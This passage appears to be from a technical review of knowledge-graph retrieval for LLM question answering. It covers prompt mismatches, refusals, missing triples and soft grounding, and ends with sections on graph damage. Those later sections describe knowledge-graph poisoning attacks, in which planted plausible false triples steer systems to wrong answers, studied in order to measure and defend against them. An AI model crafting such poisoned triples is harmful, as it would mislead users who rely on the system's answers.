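The table shows F1 under the strict and permissive prompts, and under an unrestricted prompt that told the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. Canedo used the unrestricted prompt only when the model was given no facts.

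| Prompt | Correct subgraph | Wrong subgraph | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.579 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Permissive | 0.627 | 0.231 | Not tested |
| Unrestricted | – | – | 0.299 |

The wrong subgraph reduced F1 to almost zero under the strict prompt, but under the permissive one the models kept more than a third of their score by using what they had learned in training. Under the permissive prompt, F1 with the wrong subgraph was 0.551 on questions a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions it could not. A model asked about a hospital's or company's private records would have almost no learned knowledge to use, because it has not seen those records in training.

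Canedo reports a difference of −0.068 between the scores of 0.231 and 0.299, with a 95% interval from −0.098 to −0.039. The two scores come from different prompts, and Canedo acknowledges that the wording could account for some or all of the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a wrong subgraph stops models from using some of what they know. A fair comparison needs the score for the permissive prompt with no facts, which is missing from the table.

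Two models scored higher with a wrong subgraph than with none. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 to 0.387, and GPT-5 Mini from 0.282 to 0.356. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027 with the wrong subgraph. Canedo argues that the prompts can't easily explain this difference, because every model received the same ones. That argument isn't conclusive, since models can react differently to the same change of wording.

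Another reason to treat these small gains with caution is that the scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini combine results from two token limits. Across the experiments, these models returned 971 blank replies because they reached the limit before answering, and Canedo reran those trials with a higher one.

### How mismatched prompts made graphs look harmful

The same kind of mismatch caused the finding that Canedo retracted. It arose in four steps, each of which seems reasonable on its own:

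1. The prompts with a subgraph were strict, so that the models would read the triples and not answer from memory.
2. To create the baseline, Canedo removed the triples. An order to use only the supplied facts makes little sense without facts, so the baseline did not include it.
3. The graph condition scored 0.082 lower than the baseline on three-hop questions and 0.338 lower on four-hop questions.
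4. Canedo took this as evidence that a subgraph written as text interferes with multi-hop reasoning.

Only the models without a graph were allowed to use their parametric knowledge. Suppose a subgraph about France's president lacks the triple about his spouse. A model that follows the strict prompt declines to answer and scores 0. Without the subgraph or the restriction, the same model answers "Brigitte Macron" from memory and scores 1. The instruction to use only the supplied facts, rather than the graph itself, caused the lower score.

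The problem was worse on the harder QALD questions because their subgraphs often lacked the full answer and the models could answer more of them from memory. Without a graph, F1 was 0.427 on QALD and 0.231 on the easier LC-QuAD.

When the prompt contains no facts, instructing the model to use only the supplied facts lowers F1 from 0.299 to 0.035. A differently worded version of the instruction gave 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase. Canedo points out that this gap comes from an experiment that supplied no facts, so it doesn't measure how much the instruction lowers F1 in a working system that supplies evidence.

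Canedo then used the strict prompt in both conditions.

| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 46 | 36 | 29 | 12 |
| F1 with no facts | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| F1 with the correct subgraph | 0.823 | 0.567 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| Difference | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |

The graph now helps at one, two and three hops, and those gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The four-hop result is inconclusive (p = 0.109). Seven of its 12 questions showed no benefit, and without the two largest gains the average falls to +0.028. The gains decline steadily across the table, but longer chains of facts may not be the cause. All the one- and two-hop questions come from LC-QuAD and all the three- and four-hop questions from QALD, so some other difference between the two sets could be responsible.

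Matching the prompts shows what the triples contribute under a given instruction, but it can overstate their practical value. A model that may use only the supplied facts scores almost nothing when there are none, so the gain from correct triples will look large. Someone deciding whether to install a graph needs to compare the system with the same model answering freely. On the QALD questions, the models scored 0.427 when they answered freely and 0.270 with the strict prompt and the correct subgraph. The lower score is a valid result for the strict system as a whole, but it was a mistake to blame the graph for it.

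The choice of baseline also helps explain why Canedo's gains are much larger than those in the clinical tests. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found no clear benefit from a graph on medical exam questions, but their baseline models could use anything learned in training. Canedo's questions concern Wikidata entities that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, but the strict baseline kept the models from using that knowledge.

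It's still unclear whether a graph can harm a model that is allowed to combine the triples with its own knowledge. The closest available comparison is between the permissive prompt with the correct subgraph and the unrestricted prompt without facts. The prompt with the subgraph scored 0.699 higher at one hop, 0.234 higher at two and 0.061 higher at three, though the three-hop difference could be chance.

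On four-hop questions, F1 fell from 0.545 without the graph to 0.425 with it (p = 0.006). But this result comes from 12 questions, and only four of their subgraphs contained the answer. The two conditions also used different prompts, which is the same flaw that was behind the retracted finding. A convincing test would use the permissive prompt in both conditions and many more four-hop questions with complete subgraphs.

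The experiments also do not show how much the strict prompt reduces accuracy when the subgraph is correct. The strict prompt requires a line that begins "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allows free-form replies that the scoring program often could not read in the usual way. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one when Canedo used a backup method to read those replies, and 0.039 higher without it. Both differences were statistically significant, so testing more questions would not settle the matter, and both prompts need to ask for the same format.

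Canedo also tested other ways of guiding the models. Asking them to give their evidence before the answer raised the accuracy of cited evidence by 0.028 but lowered F1 by 0.021. Telling them to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions with two to four hops. Splitting a question into hops and giving the models only the correct triples for each one produced an F1 of 0.520, compared with 0.578 when they received the whole subgraph at once.

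### Declining to answer and giving a false one

The F1 of 0.005 with a wrong subgraph is ambiguous because F1 doesn't separate refusals from false answers. Canedo interprets the score as models declining to answer, but also warns that models don't detect a wrong subgraph. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a model that declines when the facts don't fit the question has given the user a useful warning. Counting refusals separately could resolve the ambiguity.

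Li and colleagues did count refusals. In their prompt, they ask for an answer based on the triples but don't explicitly forbid parametric knowledge. The table shows how often each system declined to answer CWQ questions.

| System | Graph contains the answer | Graph lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphRAG with Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 29% |
| SubgraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 20% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 0% | 0% |

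Both SubgraphRAG readers declined more often when the graph lacked the answer, but they still attempted at least 70% of those questions. Llama gave 1,052 answers to those questions, and 933 were wrong. In 819 of the wrong answers, Llama named something that appeared in the retrieved triples. A system can therefore give false answers taken from its graph, even if every triple in the graph is true.

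Li and colleagues also tested random triples, after removing any that contained the answer. The results below are for CWQ questions whose answers are in the full graph. The last column is their score from 0 to 100, which penalises wrong answers.

| Reader | Triples | Hits | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Random, without the answer | 31.6 | 48.8 |
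| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 34.0 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random, without the answer | 23.0 | 43.8 |

The useless triples sharply lowered both models' Hits. But GPT-4o-mini's penalised score rose, so it must also have given fewer wrong answers, probably because it declined to answer more often. Llama's penalised score barely changed. On WebQSP, GPT-4o-mini's Hits fell by 22 points, but its penalised score fell by only 3. Whether useless triples make a system worse therefore depends partly on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

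A refusal can still contain a false statement. One CWQ question asks which film starring Logan Lerman was edited by Thomas J. Nordberg. The answer is *What Women Want*, but the model did not find it among Nordberg's films in the retrieved triples. It correctly observed that the lists of Lerman's and Nordberg's films had none in common, then contradicted itself by stating that Nordberg had edited *Fury*. Li and colleagues present this reply as an example of a refusal. A script that reads only lines marked as answers would miss the false claim, which is in the explanation.

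## Missing triples: what an incomplete graph does to answers

Irrelevant triples did little harm in Canedo's tests because the prompt still contained the triples that led to the answer. Real graphs often lack some of these triples. When researchers deleted triples from Freebase, three retrieval systems became less accurate, but all three still did better than without a graph. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that giving a model one of the facts it needs can cause more confident errors than giving it none.

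### Why longer chains break more often

Suppose each triple in a graph is missing with probability d, independently of the others. If only one path of k triples leads to the answer, all k are present with probability (1 − d)^k.

| Share of triples missing | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
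| 40% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% |

When a fifth of the triples are missing, the path needed to answer a one-hop question is intact 80% of the time, but the path for a three-hop question is intact only 51% of the time.

Missing triples do less harm when the graph has more than one path to the answer. To find out which country Justin Bieber was born in, a system can use the triple (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada) or go through his place of birth, London in Ontario, which the graph links to Canada. When d is 0.2, the direct path fails with probability 0.2 and the two-hop path with probability 0.36. Both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so at least one survives about 93% of the time. This calculation holds only if the paths have no triple in common. If every path to the answer runs through (France, president, Emmanuel Macron), the chance that at least one survives is at most 80%, the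 chance that this triple is present.

Freebase questions seem to have many alternative paths to their answers. *CBR-iKB* (2022) reports that deleting half of all triples affected only 15% of questions. The figure would be at least 50% if each question had a single path, and about 13% if each had three separate one-triple paths. Random deletion can therefore look milder than it is, because most test questions still have a complete path.

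Real gaps also tend to cluster. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, note that one missing seed entity can remove a whole neighbourhood, and that rare relations may be missing more often than common ones. Clustering makes alternative paths less useful because they tend to fail together. When questions have only a single path, clustering leaves more paths intact than the formula predicts, because the gaps fall on fewer questions.

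### Deleting triples from Freebase

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, tested three systems on WebQSP and the mostly multi-hop CWQ. These were Reasoning on Graphs, which plans relation paths, Think-on-Graph, which explores hop by hop, and G-Retriever, which selects a connected subgraph. The researchers removed triples in two ways:

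- In random deletion, they removed 5%, 10% or 20% of all the triples in the graph.
- In path disruption, they found the shortest paths from the seed entity to the answer, picked one at random and deleted one of its triples.

Accuracy here is the average share of a question's correct answers that appear in the reply.

| System and test set | Full graph | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | One path broken | No graph |
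|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs, WebQSP | 76.8 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| Think-on-Graph, WebQSP | 44.2 | 43.7 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.4 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, CWQ | 57.5 | 57.3 | 55.9 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 |
| Think-on-Graph, CWQ | 48.9 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.4 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 14.9 |

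No system fell below its no-graph baseline. Think-on-Graph came closest when one path was broken on WebQSP, keeping only 3.6 of the 9.6 points the full graph had added. Reasoning on Graphs lost more points (11.3) but kept over half of its gain.

In every row, breaking one path did more harm than deleting a fifth of the graph, although it removed only one triple per question. This makes sense because path disruption breaks a useful path for every question, while random deletion leaves many of those paths intact.

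The results don't confirm that multi-hop questions suffer most. Deleting 20% of the triples lowered the three systems' scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points on WebQSP and by 1.6 to 4.3 on CWQ. Before the deletion, two of the three systems answered fewer questions correctly on CWQ than on WebQSP, so they had fewer right answers to lose there. Zhou and colleagues also do not break the scores down by number of hops. The arithmetic describes only whether the path survives in the graph, but the drop in accuracy also depends on whether the system would have found and used that path.

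The systems often failed to use an alternative path when one existed. After the researchers deleted the triple that gives Bieber's nationality, all three systems got his country of birth wrong, even though the paths through his place of birth and a former home remained. G-Retriever answered "Ontario" and Reasoning on Graphs answered "London", which are places connected with him but not countries. All three systems failed on Nigeria's time zone when the direct triple was deleted, although the graph still listed the time zone of Bauchi, one of Nigeria's states. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the systems rely on familiar retrieval patterns. They acknowledge that some deletions leave no way to infer the answer, but they don't report how many.

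Without a graph, the models in this experiment scored between 15% and 50%, which is low by 2026 standards. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) tested newer models on the same two question sets, and GPT-5.5 without a graph scored 79.1% on WebQSP and 74.0% on CWQ by Hits@1. In the deletion experiments, Reasoning on Graphs scored 61.8% Hits on CWQ with the full graph. The two studies score answers somewhat differently, but the 12-point gap suggests that a current model with no graph would beat this older system with a complete one. This doesn't show that an incomplete graph would make GPT-5.5 worse. Testing that would require running GPT-5.5 with and without the incomplete graph, under matching prompts.

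### Which triple is missing, and whether a system can replace it

The formula treats every triple on a path as equally important, but the last one contains the answer. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) took 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, each with a small graph of supporting facts, and deleted up to 30% of the triples in that graph. They compared deleting triples at random, near the answer, near the seed entities and by whole relation type. Deletions near the answer did the most damage across trained graph models, agents and language models given the graph directly. Deletions near the seed entities often made no difference and sometimes improved the answers.

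The small graph about France suggests why. If it lacks the triple naming Emmanuel Macron as president but still contains the one naming his wife, a model that knows who the president is can fill in the first hop and find the answer in the graph. If the spouse triple is missing, the graph no longer contains the answer. Another explanation is that the deleted triples near the seed entities were often irrelevant. Wang and colleagues chose them by position, not by whether they were needed to answer the question, so the result doesn't prove that models can usually do without the first hop.

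Some systems try to replace missing triples. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) has the language model supply them from parametric knowledge or infer them from nearby facts. It tests this by deleting triples from each question's known reasoning path, which is a harder test than deleting them at random.

El Khatib and Difallah's system, XoG, predicts the triple mainly from patterns in the rest of the graph. Suppose Emmanuel Macron has no spouse triple:

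1. XoG counts how often each relation occurs with entities of the same type. Many people in the graph have a spouse, so "spouse" becomes a candidate relation for Macron.
2. An embedding model, trained on the incomplete graph, ranks the entities most likely to be at the other end of that relation.
3. The language model picks from the ranked list, using the question as a guide.

On incomplete graphs, XoG beat comparable systems that also had no training on question answering, and this held across several language models. But a predicted triple can still be wrong. If the embedding model ranks the wrong people highly and the language model picks one of them, the system adds a false triple to its evidence.

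### Is one fact worse than none?

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) argues that a model is more likely to give a confident wrong answer when it has one confirmed fact from a reasoning chain than when it has none. The proposed explanation is that the fact anchors the model to that chain. The model then fills in the missing steps from parametric knowledge and states the result fluently, even when it is wrong. Under this explanation, a model that has every intermediate fact no longer has gaps to fill.

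The main experiment used 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, a test set that also gives the answer to each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received passages from an ordinary text search, along with the correct answers to zero, one, two or all three steps. Lathkar estimated the model's confidence from how often it used hedging phrases and specific names.

A separate system that used a knowledge graph scored higher than text search on 99 of the questions, but not on the other 61. The measure, which Lathkar calls parametric hallucination confidence, is the probability that a random question from the 99 received a more confident answer than a random question from the 61. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to which group a question is in.

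| Step answers supplied | Score | p-value against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.214 |

Lathkar takes the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 as evidence of anchoring and the fall to 0.536 as evidence that missing facts cause the confident errors.

These scores aren't error rates. Lathkar grouped the questions by whether the graph system did better, so a question that both systems failed equally badly goes into the second group. That group probably contains many wrong answers, because text search averaged a token F1 of only 0.083 across MuSiQue. Lathkar also fixed the groups before adding any facts. If one fact led the model to the right answer on 20 questions, those questions would stay in the same groups, and a confident correct answer could raise the score. The experiment therefore can't show that confident errors became more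 common.

The rise may be due to chance. Each p-value compares one score with 0.5, and none tests the difference between the first two scores. With groups of 99 and 61, a standard approximation gives each score a standard error of about 0.045. The rise is only 0.043, which could easily occur by chance unless the model's confidence on each question was very similar in the two conditions.

Lathkar's other experiments mostly show a fall after the first fact.

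| Model and test | No facts | One fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three hops | 0.613 | 0.656 |
| The same answers, with a fuller measure of confidence | 0.616 | 0.589 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three hops, no retrieved passages | 0.594 | 0.534 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, two hops | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, four hops | 0.672 | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three hops | 0.570 | 0.526 |
| The same answers, with the fuller measure | 0.614 | 0.662 |
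| Llama 3.1 8B, three hops | 0.616 | 0.591 |
| GPT-4o, three hops, rating its own confidence | 0.730 | 0.684 |

The score rose in only two of the nine comparisons. Lathkar explains most of the others, suggesting for example that weaker models need more facts before they commit to a chain, and that anchoring requires retrieved passages as well as a confirmed fact. These explanations are possible, but they came after the results and need new tests. Lathkar also proposes a law that the score should rise after n/3 facts, rounded down, for a question with n hops. For four-hop questions, the rise should therefore come after one fact. The score fell instead, but Lathkar counts the prediction as confirmed.

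More direct measurements of Claude Sonnet's confidence don't support the mechanism either. By the fuller measure, one fact raised average confidence by 0.022 in the group where the graph system did better and by 0.024 in the other group. Both increases were small, with no sign of a larger effect where text search was failing.

The best evidence for anchoring comes from GPT-4o. Lathkar sampled three answers to each question and measured how much they agreed. After one fact, agreement rose by 0.027 in the first group and by only 0.003 in the second, as the mechanism predicts. However, the larger rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

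Lathkar also reports a remedy, which is to tell the model how many facts it is missing and ask it to express uncertainty. The score after one fact was 0.538 for GPT-4o with this notice and 0.656 for Claude Sonnet without it. Because the models differ, the difference in scores may have nothing to do with the notice.

Anchoring remains plausible, and a system that retrieves only one triple of a three-hop chain would be a natural place to test it. A direct test would mark each answer right or wrong after every added fact and count the wrong answers the model gave with high confidence. It should also supply the facts as triples, since these experiments used passages from a text search.

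### Why no rule can sort true from false when the facts are missing

One way to prevent invented answers is to reject everything the graph doesn't support. The strict prompt applies this rule imperfectly, because a model can fail to follow it. Li and Song prove that such a rule has an unavoidable drawback.

An answer is unsupported if the observed graph contains neither adequate evidence for it nor reliable evidence against it. The observed graph is whatever the system retrieved, which may be much less than the full graph. A hard rule either keeps or rejects a candidate answer based on the question, the answer and the observed graph. No hard rule can both reject every false unsupported answer and keep every true answer whose facts are missing from the observed graph.

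Their example is a CWQ question that asks when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. The team is the San Francisco Giants and the expected answer is 2014. Suppose the observed graph names the team and lists its wins in 2010 and 2012, but has no triple about 2014. Two different worlds could have produced this graph:

- In world A, the Giants won in 2014, and the triple is missing.
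- In world B, the Giants did not win in 2014, so there is no such triple to find.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The question, the observed graph and the candidate answer "2014" are identical in both worlds.
2. A hard rule uses only these inputs, so it must make the same decision in both worlds.
3. If it keeps "2014", it has kept a false unsupported answer in world B. If it rejects "2014", it has rejected a true answer in world A. Either way, it fails one of the two requirements.

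Choosing at random doesn't help. If the rule keeps the answer with probability r, it makes an error with probability r in world B and 1 − r in world A. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

A better model or search of the same triples can't solve this problem, because the triples don't contain the information that separates the two worlds. Retrieving more evidence can, because it changes the observed graph. The argument also doesn't apply when someone can guarantee that the graph is complete for the relation in question. For example, if a league's official database lists every championship, world A is impossible and rejecting "2014" is correct.

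The theorem rules out a perfect rule, but a hard rule could still be right 99% of the time if few triples are missing. If 20% of the triples are missing independently, however, a rule that requires a complete path will reject a correct three-hop answer 49% of the time when there is no alternative path.

### Lowering the probability of unsupported answers

Li and Song propose soft grounding, which makes an unsupported answer less likely without excluding it. They apply it to whole chains of reasoning, but it is simpler to explain with final answers. The new probability of answer a is

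P(a) = P₀(a) × e^(−λE(a)) / Z

P₀(a) is the probability the model gives the answer without the graph, and E(a) is a penalty for disagreeing with the graph. The number λ sets how strongly the graph counts, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all candidate answers, which makes the probabilities add to 1. When λ is 0, the graph has no effect.

The penalty is what distinguishes this method from a hard rule:

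E(a) = min(cost of the best supporting path, κ)

If no path supports the answer, the cost of the best path is infinite, and the penalty is κ. Because κ is finite, the answer keeps some probability. Letting κ grow without limit gives a hard rule. Li and Song add that an answer the graph contradicts should receive a larger penalty than one it fails to support.

Among all possible ways of assigning probabilities, the formula gives the one that minimises the sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original probabilities and λ times the average penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

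Suppose that without the graph about the Giants, the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to 2014, 0.20 to 2012 and 0.10 to 2010 as the year of their latest win. The latest win in the graph is 2012, so the graph supports 2012 and contradicts 2010. Let the penalties be 1 for 2014, which the graph doesn't support, 0 for 2012 and 3 for 2010.

| Answer | Status | Model alone | Penalty | Soft, λ = 1 | Soft, λ = 2 | Hard rule |
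|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Unsupported | 0.70 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2012 | Supported | 0.20 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 2010 | Contradicted | 0.10 | 3 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0 |

For λ = 1, the numerator is 0.70 × e⁻¹ = 0.258 for 2014, 0.20 for 2012 and 0.10 × e⁻³ = 0.005 for 2010. These add up to 0.463, so the result for 2014 is 0.258 / 0.463 = 0.56.

In world A, where the 2014 triple is merely missing, soft grounding with λ = 1 still ranks the true answer first. The hard rule returns 2012, which is false even though a complete chain of true triples supports it.

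In world B, the model's guess of 2014 is wrong. The numbers are the same as in world A, so soft grounding still ranks the false answer first, at 56%, while the hard rule gives the right one. Correcting the error would require λ above ln(0.70 / 0.20), or about 1.25, but that would also move the right answer out of first place in world A. Soft grounding is still subject to the impossibility result, but it lets the designer choose how to divide the errors between the two worlds.

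The best setting depends on how complete the graph is. In this example, ranking 2014 first is the better choice only if more than half of such conflicts come from missing triples. Li and Song therefore recommend a larger penalty for missing support where coverage is high. A large penalty might suit a hospital's record of its own prescriptions, while a small one might suit a volunteer-edited graph's record of people's relatives.

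The system can also decline to answer when its top probability is too low. With a threshold of 0.8, it would decline the question about the Giants at either value of λ. When λ is 1, the top answer is 2014, which is correct in world A and false in world B. When λ is 2, the top answer is 2012, which is correct only in world B. In both cases, declining avoids a false answer in one world but loses a correct answer in the other. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that answers with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, at most 20% of the answers the system gives will be wrong. The formula doesn't ensure calibration, however, and the error rate can exceed 20% if the model is overconfident.

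Li and Song ran no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether soft grounding reduces factual errors in practice. To use it, someone would have to choose the penalties and estimate the model's probabilities, for instance by sampling many answers. An answer that never appears among the candidates has a probability of zero, and the formula can't raise that probability, however strongly the graph supports the answer. A larger λ also makes the system more sensitive to mistakes in the graph. If every penalty is off by at most 0.1, an answer's probability can change by up to about 0.05 when λ is 1 and 0.10 when λ is 2.

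## False triples: how much damage a graph can take before it does harm

A false triple gives the model a wrong fact instead of just leaving one out. Sui and colleagues damaged DBpedia graphs at random and found that facts from the graph still made answers more accurate until about half of the links were damaged. The margin may be smaller in other settings, because these errors were random and the models made many unsupported claims on their own. In another experiment, at most 20 well-placed false triples per question cut one system's F1 from 70% to 38%.

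### Random damage

OKGQA-P keeps OKGQA's open-ended questions but damages the graph. The table shows the four kinds of damage applied to the triple (France, president, Emmanuel Macron).

| Damage | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | Two links trade relations | (France, president, Paris) and (France, capital, Emmanuel Macron) |
| Relation replacement | A wrong relation replaces the right one | (France, borders, Emmanuel Macron) |
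| Edge rewiring | The link points to a different entity | (France, president, Brigitte Macron) |
| Edge deletion | The link disappears | No triple |

The first three create false triples and also remove true ones. Deletion creates no false triples, so it tests an incomplete graph rather than an incorrect one. Sui and colleagues varied the share of links they damaged and scored the answers with FActScore.

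When the model received single triples or paths, its score fell sharply as the damage increased. At about 50% damage, it scored lower than the baseline, in which the model reasoned step by step without a graph. Replacing relations did more harm than the other kinds of damage, and the graph then improved the score only when damage was below about 40%. The score fell least when the model received connected subgraphs, even at high levels of damage.

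The 40% figure probably reflects the effect of absurd triples rather than believable errors. For relation replacement, Sui and colleagues' formula picks the relation that a scoring model rates as least likely to fit the two entities. This would usually produce something absurd, although they describe the resulting triples as similar in meaning to the originals but incorrect. Their measurements also suggest this, since relation replacement lowered the estimated likelihood that triples in the damaged graph belonged to the original graph more than the other methods did.

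Sui and colleagues don't test why connected subgraphs did better. One possible reason is that a retriever that scores each triple separately can rank a damaged one highly. For a question about France's president, (France, president, Paris) is still a good match. A connected subgraph may include more of the surrounding facts, some of which could show the model that something is wrong.

### Why 50% is not a safety margin

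Sui and colleagues argue that a graph should reduce errors in practice because volunteers keep Wikidata far below 50% damage. They are surely right about Wikidata, but the comparison with 50% is less reassuring than it seems.

The step-by-step baseline of 54.3% is weak, because step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score. The 57.5% that GPT-4o scored with worked examples and no graph is a fairer comparison. If its score with single triples fell in a straight line from 72.5% on the intact graph to 54.3% at 50% damage, it would drop below 57.5% at about 41% damage.

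A graph's overall error rate can also be very different from the error rate among the triples that a particular question needs. Suppose 1% of a graph's triples are false, but all the errors are in the "spouse" relation, which accounts for 2% of the triples. Half of the spouse triples would then be false. As with missing triples, the risk grows with each hop. If 10% of triples were false and the errors were independent, about 27% of three-hop chains would contain at least one false triple.

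The length of the answers probably also made the damage look milder. In a paragraph with 20 claims, one false triple may spoil only one of them, but it can spoil the whole answer to a short question. The OKGQA prompt also introduces the triples as facts that "might be relevant", which leaves the model free to ignore them, as a strict prompt would not.

### Well-placed false triples

Random errors are often easy to ignore because they don't answer the question. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared them with errors chosen to mislead. It tested four systems on questions about Freebase, adding up to 20 false triples per question and leaving every true triple in place. The random triples involved an entity from the question but were otherwise arbitrary, while the targeted ones supported a plausible wrong answer.

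F1 here compares lists of answers instead of words. It combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the system gives. The table shows the results on WebQSP.

| System | Original graph | Random false triples | Targeted false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
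| G-Retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |

Adding 20 random false triples lowered Reasoning on Graphs' score by 3 points, while adding 20 targeted ones lowered it by 32. On the harder CWQ questions, the losses were 5 and 18 points. The graph for a WebQSP question has about 3,950 links on average, according to Dell'Oro's 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*. Twenty false triples add only about half of one percent to it.

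Since the true triples were still in the graph, Reasoning on Graphs often gave a correct answer alongside the false ones. The share of its answers that were correct fell from 74% to 34%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 86% to 76%. But a user who reads only the first answer would have found it correct for 80% of questions before the attack and 48% after it.

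Retrieval was the main weakness. Reasoning on Graphs and SubgraphRAG retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the questions. The language model then rejected many of these triples, which an exact database query can't do. On CWQ, when SubgraphRAG retrieved a planted answer, the model repeated it only about half the time. But when a model did repeat planted answers, they usually made up a large part of its reply.

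Zhao and colleagues suggest that Graph-Constrained Reasoning resisted false triples better than Reasoning on Graphs because a general-purpose model chooses its final answer, whereas Reasoning on Graphs normally uses a model fine-tuned on the graph. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because when they gave Reasoning on Graphs the same general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, its F1 still fell by 36%, compared with 10% for Graph-Constrained Reasoning. Most of the difference probably comes from which triples each system retrieves and how it presents them.

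They also report that readers better at using a graph are more sensitive to false triples. Llama 2 lost 18 points, GPT-4 lost 24 and the fine-tuned model lost 32. But the better readers also started with higher scores. As a share of the original score, the losses were 44%, 39% and 46%, which shows no clear trend.

These results come from a deliberate attack, so they don't predict how much harm ordinary mistakes do. They matter most for graphs that many people can edit. Canedo, who cites them, recommends guarding edits to a graph as carefully as edits to the prompt.

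### Why a false triple does more harm than an irrelevant one

F1 barely changed when Canedo replaced irrelevant triples with others from an unrelated subject. Irrelevant triples don't give the model another answer the way false ones can.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question about which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. The film takes its name from a town in Massachusetts, but a single false link between Manchester and England completes a path from the film to the United Kingdom. A model that follows this path finds the right type of answer, a country, and a chain of facts that seems to support it. The film's running time would be just as useless, but it is easier to rule out because it isn't a country.

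Comparing random and targeted triples supports this explanation. Both kinds were false, and the researchers added the same number of each, but the targeted triples did more harm because they led to a believable answer to the question. Similar false triples can also arise by accident, for instance when a program that extracts triples from text confuses two places with similar names.

### When a false triple overrides a correct belief

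A model that can answer a question correctly without the graph has some protection against false triples, because it can detect when a triple conflicts with what it learned in training. Dell'Oro tested how often this protection works by changing the correct answers to 1,462 WebQSP questions everywhere they appeared in the graph, using four levels of strangeness.

The table covers questions that GPT-4.1 nano answered correctly without a graph and for which the system found a suitable path to the altered answer. It shows the percentage of replies that gave the graph's false answer and the percentage that gave the original answer from memory. The remaining replies matched neither answer.

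| Change | Example | Graph-Constrained Reasoning: graph / memory | Reasoning on Graphs: graph / memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Thomas Washington | 72 / 11 | 57 / 26 |
| Significant | Yi Zhou | 59 / 13 | 46 / 24 |
| Comical | Benjamjam Franklerford | 69 / 12 | 50 / 31 |
| Incomprehensible | Eight meaningless characters | 28 / 28 | 8 / 50 |

Slight changes usually overrode the model's prior knowledge, while meaningless strings did so much less often. But comical names overrode it more often than significant changes did, so stranger changes were not always less effective. This may be because a comical name still resembles the original, while a significant change replaces it with an unrelated one.

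A model that rejects a false triple may still answer incorrectly. When Dell'Oro replaced every occurrence of the answer with a meaningless string, the model using Graph-Constrained Reasoning returned the original answer only 28% of the time, and 44% of its replies matched neither the original answer nor the replacement. The change left no true triple to help the model, whereas the true triples were still available in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

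The strict prompt also encouraged the model to follow the graph. It warned that the answer might seem incorrect or incomprehensible, so a model that repeated "Thomas Washington" was following instructions. The rates would probably be lower with a permissive prompt. In ClashEval, an earlier test with altered text passages, GPT-4o abandoned a correct belief 31% of the time and GPT-3.5 63%. Dell'Oro suggests that the prompt may partly explain why the rates for Graph-Constrained Reasoning were higher.

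*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this kind of conflict as a competition between two signals, one from the supplied context and one from the model's memory. The stronger signal determines the answer, whether or not it is correct. On this account, a false triple is most likely to override the model's memory when the triple is plausible and the memory of the fact is weak.

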